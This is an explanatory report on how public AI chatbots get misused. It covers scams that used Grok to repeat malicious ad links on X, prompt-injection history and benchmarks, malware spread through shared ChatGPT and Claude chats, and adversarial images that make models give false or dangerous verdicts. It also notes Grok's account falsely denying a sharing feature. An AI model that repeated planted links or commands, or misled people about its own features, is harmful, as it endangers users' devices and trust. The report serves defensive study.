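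The Verge's *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reports the most informative check. Its reporter asked Grok's private chatbot to compare Musk with LeBron James, and the chatbot said James had the better physique. If clever questions alone explained the answers on X, the private version should have been just as easy to lead. The difference suggests that something specific to the X version contributed, though one answer is weak evidence because chatbots' answers vary between attempts.

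Engadget notes that the praise of Musk began within days of the Grok 4.1 update. The Daily Beast, citing The Washington Post, reports that some replies seemed to have disappeared and that Grok became more restrained, ranking Musk among the ten best human beings ever instead of first. xAI did not explain the apparent deletions. Its reply to Engadget was again "Legacy Media Lies".

The most likely explanation combines the two views, with users picking the subjects and a bias in the bot producing the verdicts. Nobody outside xAI can say where the bias came from or whether anyone intended it. Which explanation is right matters for judging risk, because Musk's implies that a false answer took some skill to obtain. If plain questions were enough, anybody could have obtained one, including people who took the answer seriously.

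The Verge also looked at the system prompt that xAI publishes on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Three days earlier, the company had added a line telling Grok not to rely on beliefs "stated in past Grok posts" or expressed by Musk or xAI. The line was already there when The Verge reported Grok's embarrassing praise as a new development, so it was not a response to that praise. It closely resembles the July instruction. xAI may have restored a line that it had dropped, or copied it from one version of Grok to another.

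If the new instruction was in force on X, it did not stop Grok from ranking Musk above everyone else. The praise may have had nothing to do with earlier posts or Musk's opinions, in which case the instruction did not apply. Or the model may not have followed it, since an instruction makes some answers less likely but does not rule them out. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, had told NPR in July that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still predicting the next word.

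One possible defence is to show the request beside each reply, which would have let readers judge Musk's explanation for themselves even after the posts had spread as screenshots. xAI's instructions apply only to Grok, so another company's AI search tool can still find a news story about "MechaHitler" when somebody asks it for Grok's surname.

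## Planted text that Grok read and repeated on X

A person can make a bot repeat something in public by putting it in the posts that the bot reads before it answers. In 2025 scammers did this with advertisements on X.

### Malicious links under paid advertisements

X bans links in promoted posts, which helps keep malicious links out of its advertising. On 3 September 2025 Nati Tal, head of the research arm of the security company Guardio, posted that scammers had found a way around the rule. ForkLog reproduces his post.

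Scammers paid X to promote videos, mostly with adult content as bait, and put a malicious link in a part of the advertisement that X did not scan. They then asked Grok an ordinary question about the video. Grok read the whole advertisement and included the link in its public reply. According to The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025), the links led through disreputable advertising networks to fake CAPTCHA tests and software that steals information.

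Grok's reply placed a clickable link under a promoted video that X was already showing to a large audience. SecureWorld's *Hackers Exploit Grok AI to Spread Malware Through Promoted Ads* (2025) argues that the link was more credible because it came from X's own verified assistant. That is plausible, but the reports don't compare how often people clicked on a link from Grok and on the same link from a stranger.

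Guardio told The Hacker News that within a few days it had found hundreds of accounts doing this, each with hundreds or thousands of similar posts, which implies at least tens of thousands of posts in total. The accounts seemed to post nonstop for several days until X suspended them, and Guardio thought the operation looked well organised.

These are rough counts of what the scammers posted. The reports don't include the number of replies from Grok, clicks on the links or infected devices. Tal wrote of posts with millions of impressions, but an impression only means that X displayed a post on somebody's screen. The scammers had paid for many of those displays, and people who scrolled past a video may never have opened the replies. Mei and colleagues found that in ordinary conversations, Grok's replies typically get far fewer views than the posts at the top.

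Tal also wrote that the links had gained in search ranking and "domain reputation" because Grok had repeated them under such a widely seen post. That is a reason to expect a gain, but he gave no measurement of one. By 22 October, seven weeks later, his inference had been repeated as fact, in much the same way that a bot's false answer spreads. KnowBe4's *Attackers Abuse Grok to Spread Phishing Links* (2025), a summary of a report by the security company ESET, states that the posts "received amplified SEO results" and gives no figures.

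Someone could have tested the idea by tracking where the scammers' sites appeared in search results before and after Grok's replies. The sites may not have risen much, because social networks commonly label links in users' posts so that search engines do not treat them as recommendations. The case therefore documents the first two steps of the chain, in which someone elicits an answer and the bot publishes it, but does not show that a search engine or another AI system picked the answer up.

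X said very little. Global Current News reports that Tal told the company about the problem and heard unofficially that Grok's engineers had his report, while the news site BleepingComputer got no answer before it published. When ABC7 Chicago told X about the scam in December, the company replied only that it wasn't true (Knowles, 2025, *Cybercriminals using AI on X to lure users into clicking bad links*). But X had been suspending the accounts for breaking its rules. It is unclear whether it also began scanning the overlooked part of its advertisements or checking the links in Grok's replies.

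### A planted link is not a planted instruction

Andrew Bolster, a research manager at the security company Black Duck, told SecureWorld that the scam was a kind of injection in which "the injection isn't a bug, it's a feature". He meant that a language model responds to whatever it reads, malicious or not. SecureWorld concluded that such attacks are closer to social engineering, which means tricking people instead of breaking into machines.

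The scam resembles indirect prompt injection. In both, an outsider places material where an AI system will read it, and the system then produces what the outsider wanted. However, an injection contains an instruction, whereas the scammers needed to plant only a link. They gave the instruction openly by asking Grok a question, and Grok replied with the link from the advertisement.

A model that never followed a planted instruction could therefore still have posted the link. Most tests of indirect prompt injection measure how often models follow such instructions, so even a perfect score would not show that a bot was safe from this scam.

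On X, the scammers tagged Grok themselves and put onlookers at risk, whereas instructions injected into an email usually harm the person whose assistant reads it. Computer scientists call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The scammers could not put a link in the main part of an advertisement, but Grok could post one directly underneath.

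Bolster also said that Grok fits the "Lethal Trifecta", a label for AI systems that have access to private data, read untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The scam did not need private data. A bot that reads strangers' posts and replies in public has the other two features by design, so its developer cannot remove either without changing what the product does.

Besides links and instructions, people have planted altered images that led bots to false verdicts. Criminals have also used published chats.

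### From Twitter pranks to Grok 3

The idea goes back to a joke on the same social network, then called Twitter. Remoteli.io, a remote jobs site, ran a bot that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. In September 2022 users found that it would publicly follow instructions in their posts. It soon claimed responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster of 1986. Hundreds of people joined in, and the bot went offline. Riley Goodside, who three years later posted Grok 4 Heavy's "surname", had publicised the underlying weakness a few days earlier, and Simon Willison had named it prompt injection.

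This was direct injection, because the people talking to the bot supplied the instructions themselves. It was also an early case of people eliciting answers from a public bot. The pranks were fairly harmless, since the claims were absurd and anyone who opened the thread could see what had prompted them.

Some people now use the same trick to expose accounts they suspect are automated. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) presents this as a peaceful way to resist bots that inflame arguments. If the account belongs to a person, the worst likely result is confusion. The paper's example is a widely shared screenshot of an account with a Russian flag that appears to break character during an argument about the war in Ukraine. The paper labels the screenshot unverified. People can fake a screenshot or play along for fun.

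In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that the instruction could come from someone other than the user. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot and other systems. The dangers they listed included contamination of the information ecosystem, which is close to the subject of the five-step chain.

Two years later xAI released Grok 3, which apparently searched X for relevant posts every time it answered a question. In *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection*, Willison (2025) called X "one of the most hostile environments I could imagine" for a system with this weakness. Anyone could put text in front of the model by posting it on X.

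Willison was writing about a discovery by Fabian Stelzer, an X user, that instructions in a post on X could change Grok's answer to anyone whose question led it to that post. In the example, Grok wrote a short poem praising an AI product. The question contained an invented term, which made it a data void. Influencing an answer about an election or a celebrity would presumably be harder.

The example was also a single demonstration, with no count of how often it worked. Tagging Grok for a public reply was still new in March 2025, so in February an altered answer would normally have reached only the person who asked. Once Grok began replying in threads, the same weakness could affect public replies.

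### Planted instructions on the open web

It is hard to say how many posts on X contain instructions for AI systems. The two large surveys of planted instructions both relied mainly on Common Crawl, which skips websites that require a login or forbid crawling. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) points out that Common Crawl therefore contains little from X, Facebook or LinkedIn. Google said it would cover social media in a separate study.

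For its published survey, Google searched monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each. Software looked for known wording patterns, Google's Gemini model classified each match as a real prompt injection attempt or not, and people checked the results. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. The real attempts were mostly pranks, notes on how to summarise a page, business promotion, or efforts to keep AI systems away.

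A few were malicious, with instructions to steal data or delete files, but Google thought they looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no count, so the increase may be from a very small number. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

Khodayari and colleagues, whose survey put injections at about eight pages in a million, also recorded the purpose of the instructions. They found 15,387 instructions across Common Crawl and two other sources. About a tenth tried to influence reputations, for example by promoting a product or demanding a good review. These are the most relevant to the problem of false answers. They include 542 that told AI systems to cite a particular source, but all of those came from two hosts, so they are weak evidence of how common such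 instructions are across the web.

Planted instructions also tend to stay online. When the researchers looked up the affected pages in the Internet Archive, about two thirds of the copies from a year earlier already contained planted instructions.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different real injections by asking 13 models to summarise the original page containing each one. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

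The success rate was 3.9% when the researchers reduced the page to plain text and 1.1% when they left in the page's code. The code shows that a passage is hidden from human readers, which may help the model recognise it as suspicious. But about a fifth of the trials with code ended in an error, usually because the page was too long for the model, so the lower rate is partly due to missing summaries. In six trials, a model warned about the planted instruction but still followed it.

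A post on X is short and has little code around it, so plain text is probably the closer comparison. But most of the injections in this experiment were crude and not written for a particular model, so a skilled attacker might do much better.

### How current models do against determined attackers

Gray Swan, an AI security company, offered prizes to measure what skilled attackers can do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the three-week public competition, which leading AI companies and the British government's AI Security Institute helped to design or sponsor. The 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models working as agents, meaning they could take actions such as sending messages, editing code or clicking buttons.

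In each scenario, the agent was doing a harmless task for a user and read one piece of text that the participant controlled. The participant had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep the agent's final message from revealing it. About 3.2% of attempts succeeded (8,648 in total), ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Participants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom have this advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind. But the rates are per attempt, and participants could keep trying. They eventually succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

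The researchers also tested every model by replaying a selection of successful attacks. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Grok 4 resisted the replayed attacks comparatively well, behind the Claude models and roughly level with OpenAI's.

*INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, gives a higher figure than the competition's 3.2%. An AI judge counted 19.6% of attacks on undefended agents as successful, and a stricter automatic check counted 15.4%. No model openly refused more than 1% of the time, so refusals explain few of the failed attacks. *INFUSE* uses a prepared set of attacks, whereas the competition's rate includes every failed experiment by hundreds of people, some of them beginners, so the gap does not mean that models got worse in 2026.

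AI companies also publish results for their own models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) report figures from Anthropic and OpenAI. xAI published Grok's results in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Both Grok figures come from AgentDojo, a public set of tests in which an agent encounters planted instructions while using tools.

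| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios in a web browser | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 2.94% to 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Grok 4.1, with and without reasoning | AgentDojo | 5% and 1% | xAI |
| Grok 4.20 | AgentDojo | 33% | xAI |

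The tests differ too much to rank the results in the table, but the table does show progress at Anthropic. The previous Opus model had a rate of 5.5% on the Gray Swan benchmark, and Anthropic has since called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection. OpenAI's results vary greatly with the source of an instruction. One version of GPT-5.6 failed on about 0.05% of attacks sent directly in the chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in material it read while working.

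Between November 2025 and April 2026, the attack success rate that xAI reported for Grok on AgentDojo rose from 5% or less to 33%. xAI names the same test in both model cards, but it may have changed the attacks or how it ran them, so the increase does not necessarily mean that Grok became several times easier to mislead. In the April card, xAI says that safety training greatly improved the system's robustness, but it does not show the earlier result beside the new one or explain the difference.

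The contents page of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) lists a test of jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get around a model's rules, but no test of prompt injection. That month, Ars Technica reported that two months after xAI learned of the problem, planted instructions could still make Grok leak a user's private chats.

None of these tests measures how often attacks succeed against a bot that publishes its answers. The Grok 4.20 result comes closest because xAI has deployed that model on X, but it comes from AgentDojo, which tests an agent working for one user rather than a bot answering strangers in a thread. The competition's rules also fit a public bot poorly, because most participants had to hide what they had done, whereas someone who plants a link or a false claim on X needs it to appear in the reply.

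A public bot could be easier to exploit than these agents, because one extra sentence or link looks like a normal part of an answer. It could also be harder to exploit if the platform checks replies before they appear. Guardio's count of accounts is the closest thing to a measurement on X itself, but it shows only how hard the scammers tried, not how often Grok repeated their planted text.

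## Shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations in Google results

Unlike Grok's replies on X, a ChatGPT conversation stays private until the user shares it as a web page. In December 2025, security researchers found that criminals were using these shared pages to trick Mac owners into installing a program that steals passwords.

### From a private chat to a search result

According to OpenAI's help page *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, anyone who has the link to a chat shared from a personal account can open it. The shared page shows the chat as it stood when the user created or last updated the link, and by default it does not name the user. Users can also share a single answer, so somebody who coaxed ChatGPT into describing the Nether Quell spoon race could publish the description without the prompts that led to it.

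The address of a shared chat is too long and random to guess, so a crawler normally needs to find a link to it. Anthropic made this point in July 2026, when people found that Google's results included documents and small apps users had made with Claude. Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reports that the company said it does not give search engines lists of shared chats. A chat becomes searchable only after somebody posts its link where a search engine can see it, such as on a forum.

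A company can try to keep shared chats out of search results by telling crawlers not to open the pages, or by adding a "noindex" instruction to each page, which tells search engines not to list it. Using both can fail, because a crawler that is blocked from opening a page can't read the noindex instruction, and Google can still list a blocked page if other sites link to it. Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* found this combination on Claude's shared chats on 27 July, but could not establish whether the same settings were in place when Google first found them.

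If Google lists a page without opening it, people can click on the result, but Google has not copied the text. An AI search tool that relied on Google's copy would then have nothing from the chat to repeat. A shared chat's presence in search results therefore does not prove that step 3 of the chain is complete.

### What OpenAI and xAI changed in 2025

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT's sharing window included a checkbox labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with a note underneath that this would allow the chat to appear in web searches. The box was unticked by default, but the magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's results, some of them extremely private, according to The Washington Times (2025).

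Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog*, thought it was reasonable for users to be confused by the box, though many commentators could not see how anyone had misunderstood it. To understand the option, a user has to know that a link can be secret without being protected, and that a website can decide whether search engines list its pages. Willison also pointed out that hardly anyone would want a chat to appear in Google, so users might assume that the box couldn't mean that.

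On 31 July, OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, announced that the company was removing the option. He called the feature "a short-lived experiment" that made it too easy to share things by accident, in a statement reprinted in Goodwin's *ChatGPT kills Google-indexable chats over privacy fears*. OpenAI also promised to work on removing the indexed chats from search engines. They soon disappeared from Google but at first remained in Bing and DuckDuckGo, according to a PCMag report quoted in APH Networks' *After Backlash, ChatGPT Removes Option to Have Private Chats Indexed by Google*. OpenAI now tells users that shared pages are "not intended for search-engine indexing", but warns that this does not make them private.

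OpenAI made these changes to protect people who had published something by mistake. The changes did little to hinder someone who wanted to publish a misleading chat, because sharing still created a public page on ChatGPT's own site.

Grok had a similar problem on a larger scale. Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats by its own estimate, according to *Elon Musk's xAI Published Hundreds Of Thousands Of Grok Chatbot Conversations* (Martin, 2025), published in Forbes on 20 August. Grok had no equivalent of ChatGPT's checkbox, so pressing "share" made the page available to search engines, and users received no warning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had used Grok to summarise his blog posts for his team and learned from Forbes that the chat was in Google's results.

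In a consumer FAQ dated May 2025, xAI (2025) tells users that if they post a share link publicly, for example on social media, it "may be subject to indexing by a search engine". This warning would not have alerted someone like Lambert, who meant to show a chat only to colleagues. The FAQ also explains how to revoke a link. xAI did not answer Forbes's questions, and it does not seem to have announced a change like OpenAI's.

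Martin reports that when OpenAI removed its checkbox, Grok's account on X claimed that Grok had no such sharing feature, and Elon Musk replied "Grok ftw" (for the win). The claim was apparently false. Martin could not establish when xAI had added the feature, but X users had been warning since January that Grok chats were appearing in Google.

By August, some marketers wanted their chats to be found, and Martin describes them discussing how to create and share Grok conversations to make their businesses more prominent in Google. The head of one SEO agency showed Forbes how a business had used Grok to influence the search results for people looking for someone to write their PhD dissertation. Forbes could not say how well such efforts worked in general, but people were deliberately publishing chatbot answers for search engines several months before the malware campaign came to light.

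### Mac help that installed a password stealer

On 5 December 2025, the security company Huntress investigated an alert from a customer's infected Mac. According to its report, *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, the user had searched Google for how to free up disk space. Links to two shared conversations, one with ChatGPT and one with Grok, appeared near the top of the results. Both contained neat, numbered instructions and assurances that the procedure was safe.

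The user opened the ChatGPT conversation and followed its instructions, pasting a command into Terminal, the Mac program for typed commands. The command installed Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS), which collects saved passwords, browser data and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. Because the user ran the command personally, the Mac did not show its usual warnings about unfamiliar downloaded programs.

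Huntress got the same kind of results when it reworded the question in several ways, so the customer's result was not a one-off. But Huntress describes only one victim, and there is no public count of how many people opened the chats or followed the advice.

*Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025), by the security company Kaspersky, describes a similar trap for people who wanted Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. A shared ChatGPT conversation looked like a guide to installing Atlas on a Mac, but following it installed AMOS. According to Kaspersky, the criminals prompted ChatGPT until it produced the guide they wanted, then removed the earlier part of the conversation so that visitors saw only the finished instructions.

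Jonathan Semon, who co-wrote Huntress's report, suggested in IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* that the criminals might instead have had the chatbot display text from an outside page, making it look as if the chatbot had written it. Both versions produce an elicited answer, but in Semon's the chatbot would have contributed little except its appearance and web address.

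The address mattered because people who worry about fraud learn to check that a link leads to the real site, and these links did. But a genuine address shows only who runs the site, not who is responsible for the text on each page. Kaspersky notes that criminals have exploited Dropbox, Google Docs and GitHub in the same way. A shared chat also helps criminals because readers may think the advice is ChatGPT's own.

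Huntress also attributes the trick's success to its position near the top of Google, the familiar chat format and the habit of copying commands from help sites. Its conclusion that the attack was "indistinguishable from the help it impersonates" goes too far, because a line above the fake Atlas guide identified it as a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT and an anonymous user. ChatGPT, which hosted the guide, also answered that the instructions were not safe when Kaspersky asked whether to follow them, though this check helps only readers who are already suspicious enough to ask.

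### Who found it first, and how the pages reached the top

Huntress and Kaspersky both published their findings on 9 December. The earliest recorded date is 5 December, the date of Huntress's alert, but Kaspersky does not say when it made its discovery, which may have been earlier. The two companies found different bait, and neither shows that the same criminals were behind both, so the findings are best treated as separate discoveries of the same technique.

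Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) came out three days later and credits other researchers with both findings.

The accounts also differ on how the chats reached the top of Google. Huntress's report attributes their position to manipulation of Google's ranking and describes the chats as "surfaced organically", meaning without payment, but it also places both links above the organic results, where Google usually puts advertisements. Semon later told IT Brew that the customer had clicked on a sponsored result.

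An independent check supports him. The Mac blog The Eclectic Light Company ran the search about disk space on 11 December, and its article *How online search and AI can install malware* reports that the ChatGPT conversation was at the top of Google's sponsored results. The link Kaspersky found was also an advertisement. Malwarebytes writes that criminals either pay for placement or use search optimisation, but gives no example of a malicious chat that rose through ordinary ranking.

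Paid advertising therefore explains why the ChatGPT pages appeared in Google results. This also fits OpenAI's changes that summer, since an advertisement can lead to a page that Google has not indexed. The evidence for the Grok page is weaker. Its position suggests an advertisement, but Google had indexed hundreds of thousands of Grok chats a few months earlier, so the page may have appeared there through ordinary ranking.

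This limits the campaign's value as evidence for the five-step chain. Criminals elicited harmful answers, published them and got them into Google's results, where strangers found and trusted them. But an advertisement bypasses the crawler, and the person who clicks on it reads the original page. Nobody has reported that another AI system retrieved the Mac instructions and repeated them, as Bing did with chatbots' descriptions of the paper that Claude Shannon never wrote. Buying an advertisement also doesn't put a page in the index that such a system would draw from.

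Even so, the campaign suggests that a chatbot's name is useful to deceivers. The criminals could have paid to advertise any page, and they chose pages on ChatGPT's site. They presumably expected more people to trust those pages, or expected the pages to get past Google's checks more easily. How much the choice helped is unknown, because nobody has compared these pages with the same advice on an ordinary website.

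### Suspended accounts and new campaigns

Semon sent his findings to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Google told IT Brew that it had suspended the advertising accounts linked to the campaigns, and The Eclectic Light Company noticed that the malicious advertisements stopped appearing while it was preparing its article. OpenAI did not respond to IT Brew, and xAI replied with its usual "Legacy Media Lies". Semon proposed that shared conversations carry a notice advising readers not to run commands or download anything. That would be more useful than the line above the fake Atlas guide, which identified the source of the text without explaining why it mattered.

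Similar campaigns continued in 2026, many of them using Claude. In May, Malwarebytes' *Fake Claude search results lure Mac users into ClickFix attack* (2026) described sponsored results that led people looking for Claude's Mac program to real shared chats posing as official guides. Trend Micro, another security company, tracked a campaign from April to June that also moved to Claude's shared chats. After Trend Micro reported it, Anthropic banned the accounts responsible, disabled the chats and said it was adding further protections.

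Huntress' *How a Google Search for Claude Led to MacSync* describes another victim who reached a shared Claude chat through a sponsored result. The criminal had chosen the display name "Apple Support", so the instructions seemed to come from both Apple and Anthropic. Showing the author's name on a shared page therefore does not protect readers if users can choose any name.

Criminals also continued to use ChatGPT. Around June 2026, Azerbaijan's government cybersecurity service warned in *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* that Google ads were leading people to a shared page on the real ChatGPT site. The page looked like a notice that ChatGPT was temporarily unavailable, rather than a conversation, and urged visitors to download a desktop program, which was malware.

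Suspending advertisers has limited value if criminals can use other people's accounts. TechRadar's *Some Mac users think they're installing OpenAI Codex*, from August 2026, reports that criminals used stolen Google Ads accounts to spread AMOS through pages on Google Sites, Google's free service for building websites. They needed a site that people recognised, but it did not have to be a chatbot's.

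Some newer tricks would also still work even if every shared conversation were removed. In October, *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) described a fake model called "Plus 5.6" on the real ChatGPT site. Criminals had built it with a feature that lets users set up their own versions of the chatbot, and it sent people to another site with a fake security check.

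## Altered images that lead bots to give false verdicts

The criminals behind the Mac malware exploited ChatGPT's reputation by putting their instructions on its website. On X, people who doubt a post publicly ask Grok whether it is true. If someone could alter a picture so that Grok gave a false verdict, the falsehood would appear as Grok's own judgement.

### How often people ask

The news site Indicator reports that in the six months after X let users tag Grok, the most common message to the bot was "is this true?" Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), counted English-language requests for fact-checks from Grok and from Perplexity's bot on X. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) gives the latest version of that count as 1,555,275 requests between February and September 2025, or more than 6,000 a day.

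Wack and Warren also collected a 10% random sample of the requests to Grok in January and February 2026 that contained "is this true" or one of a few similar phrases. The sample had 47,899 requests, which implies about 8,000 a day in total. The two counts used different methods and cover different bots, so they don't show whether such requests have become more common.

Only about 5% of the answered requests in the 2026 sample were about whether an image or video was authentic. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers did not search for "is this real?", a natural question about a picture and one that PolitiFact's Czopek (2025) lists among the usual questions.

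*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and reports, as Mei and colleagues did, that Grok's replies typically reached small audiences. But Grok's answer is often the only check X provides. In Wack and Warren's sample, Grok replied after a median of 59 seconds. Community Notes, X's system of corrections that volunteers write and rate, displayed a note on 3.3% of the posts people had asked about, typically more than seven hours after the first question.

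About 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, so readers had to trust them. Many people seem willing to trust bots. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that bots' fact-checks changed people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies.

### Mistakes that nobody planned

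It is hard to say how often these verdicts are wrong, because even professionals disagree. Renault and colleagues hired three fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. According to Wack and Warren, Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. Grok therefore agreed with a fact-checker about as often as another fact-checker did, and not all of its disagreements were mistakes. An earlier version of the study, with 100 posts, found a wider gap, with 54.5% agreement for Grok and 64.0% among the fact-checkers.

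Chatbots can also do fairly well on settled questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), the British fact-checkers Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They analysed the answers to 22 of these questions, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Some answers were out of date or ignored differences between the UK's four nations, but no model repeated the core misinformation on the more sensitive subjects.

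In June 2025, in the first days after Israel's air strikes on Iran, an AI-generated video of a bombed airport received almost 7 million views on X, and hundreds of users asked Grok whether it was real. NPR (2025) reports that Grok's answers sometimes changed from one minute to the next. In one reply, Grok wrote that the video "likely shows real damage", and in another it called the video "likely not authentic". DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) notes that X users had adopted Grok as a fact-checker, although that was not its main purpose.

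Grok made a similar mistake after a knife attack on a train near Huntingdon, England, that November. It said an AI-generated picture of the scene was genuine and matched eyewitness accounts, according to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train attack*. When someone asked why ChatGPT had called the picture AI-generated, Grok appeared to stand by its verdict, though it later told one user that the picture was AI-generated. Matching eyewitness accounts is poor evidence that a picture is genuine, since anyone faking a picture of an attack will try to match what witnesses have described.

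Chatbots were still making such errors in five months of tests that Full Fact (2026) published in August 2026. Full Fact asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and recorded 39 major errors. Most of the models labelled an AI-generated picture of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real. Models also wrongly placed footage in Iran or Israel. Some later corrected their answers, but others gave false answers even after Full Fact had published the right one. Full Fact deliberately asked about false material, so its count does not give an error rate for everyday questions.

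Indicator suggests that Grok's assessments may be right more often than wrong over a large number of posts, but strongly advises against relying on a single assessment for fast-moving news or pictures of a conflict.

In all these cases, the bot misjudged a picture that could also have fooled a person. A study from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, examined pictures altered specifically to mislead the bot.

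### One picture, two readings

A model that answers questions about pictures first converts each picture into a long list of numbers that represents its content. Changes that a person would barely notice can alter those numbers so much that the model responds as if it had received a different picture. Researchers have known about such altered pictures, called adversarial examples, for more than a decade. In a standard demonstration, software mistakes a panda for a gibbon.

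*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) argues that altering images in ways people can't see matters now that bots act as fact-checkers. A person now looks at the same picture as the bot, and the deception works only if that person sees nothing odd. Critics had reasonably asked why such changes mattered, because an attacker could usually get the same result by cruder means, such as a sticker on a physical object.

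Suppose somebody posts a photograph of a sheep fair in Nether Quell, altered so that a model interprets it as villagers racing with spoons. A reader sees an ordinary crowd in a field and asks a bot what is happening. The bot describes a spoon race. This answer accurately reports what the bot detected in the image, and the reader has little reason to doubt it because it fits the visible crowd.

Zhang and colleagues call this "AI authority laundering". Just as money laundering makes stolen money look like honest income, this technique makes a false claim look like the bot's independent opinion. It depends on the bot's reputation, since a false verdict from a bot that people already distrusted would be of little use.

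Training a model to be honest does not help, because that training teaches the model not to assert what it has reason to think false, and in this case it has no such reason. A more honest model would describe the wrong picture just as faithfully, and people might believe it more readily. Refusing harmful requests does not help either when the request looks harmless. Unlike indirect prompt injection, this method puts no instruction in the picture for the model to ignore.

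The fault is in the model's perception and has proved very hard to fix. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 review by their co-author Florian Tramèr and others, who examined 13 recently published defences against adversarial examples and found ways to break them all.

### Six models and seven case studies

The researchers tested one model from each of six companies (Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.6 Plus, Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), along with the version of Grok that replies on X and several image generators. They had no inside access to these systems and used only long-established techniques. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have since released newer models, so the results describe the systems as they were in spring 2026.

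In the first of the seven case studies, the researchers altered eight news photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and asked each model five times whether they were authentic. Another case study used 90 altered portraits of ten people to try to make models mistake one public figure for another. The table gives the results of both.

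| Model | Called the historical event fake | Named the person the researchers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | not reported |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | declines to identify people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | declines to identify people |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not reported | 22.2% |

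On the historical photographs, Grok gave the wrong verdict in 39 of 40 answers and Claude in 15 of 40. Zhang and colleagues write that every model except Claude was wrong in most cases, but Qwen was also wrong in just under half. Seven of the eight photographs each led every model to a wrong verdict at least once in five attempts.

These figures need careful interpretation because the pictures really had been altered. In one example, ChatGPT called the moon landing photograph fake because it looked "altered / synthetic", which was true of the image it was given. Some models may have noticed the tampering and drawn the wrong conclusion about the event. The published results do not include tests of the same photographs unaltered or with meaningless noise added, which would show how much of the effect came from the intended deception. Either way, someone who sees a bot call a moon landing photograph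 fake will probably take this as a claim about the landing itself.

The case study on dangerous advice is clearer, because noticing the tampering would not have led a model to the wrong answer. The researchers altered a picture of an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects. Five of the six models, including Claude, which had resisted best on the historical photographs, said in every attempt that the medicine was safe to take during pregnancy. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the medicine and gave a warning. In a separate example, Grok said that death caps in a picture were safe to eat, although they are among the world's most poisonous mushrooms.

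With portraits, hiding who someone is was easier than making a model name a particular other person. The four models that would identify people failed to recognise the real subject in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the intended person in 22% to 54%.

GPT-5.4 and Claude declined to name anyone in this test, but both gave false answers in another. Zhang and colleagues altered a screenshot of a news article about the death of a South Korean actor. Five of the six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude, answered every time that the article was about Elon Musk, even though the text named the actor. Only Llama answered correctly.

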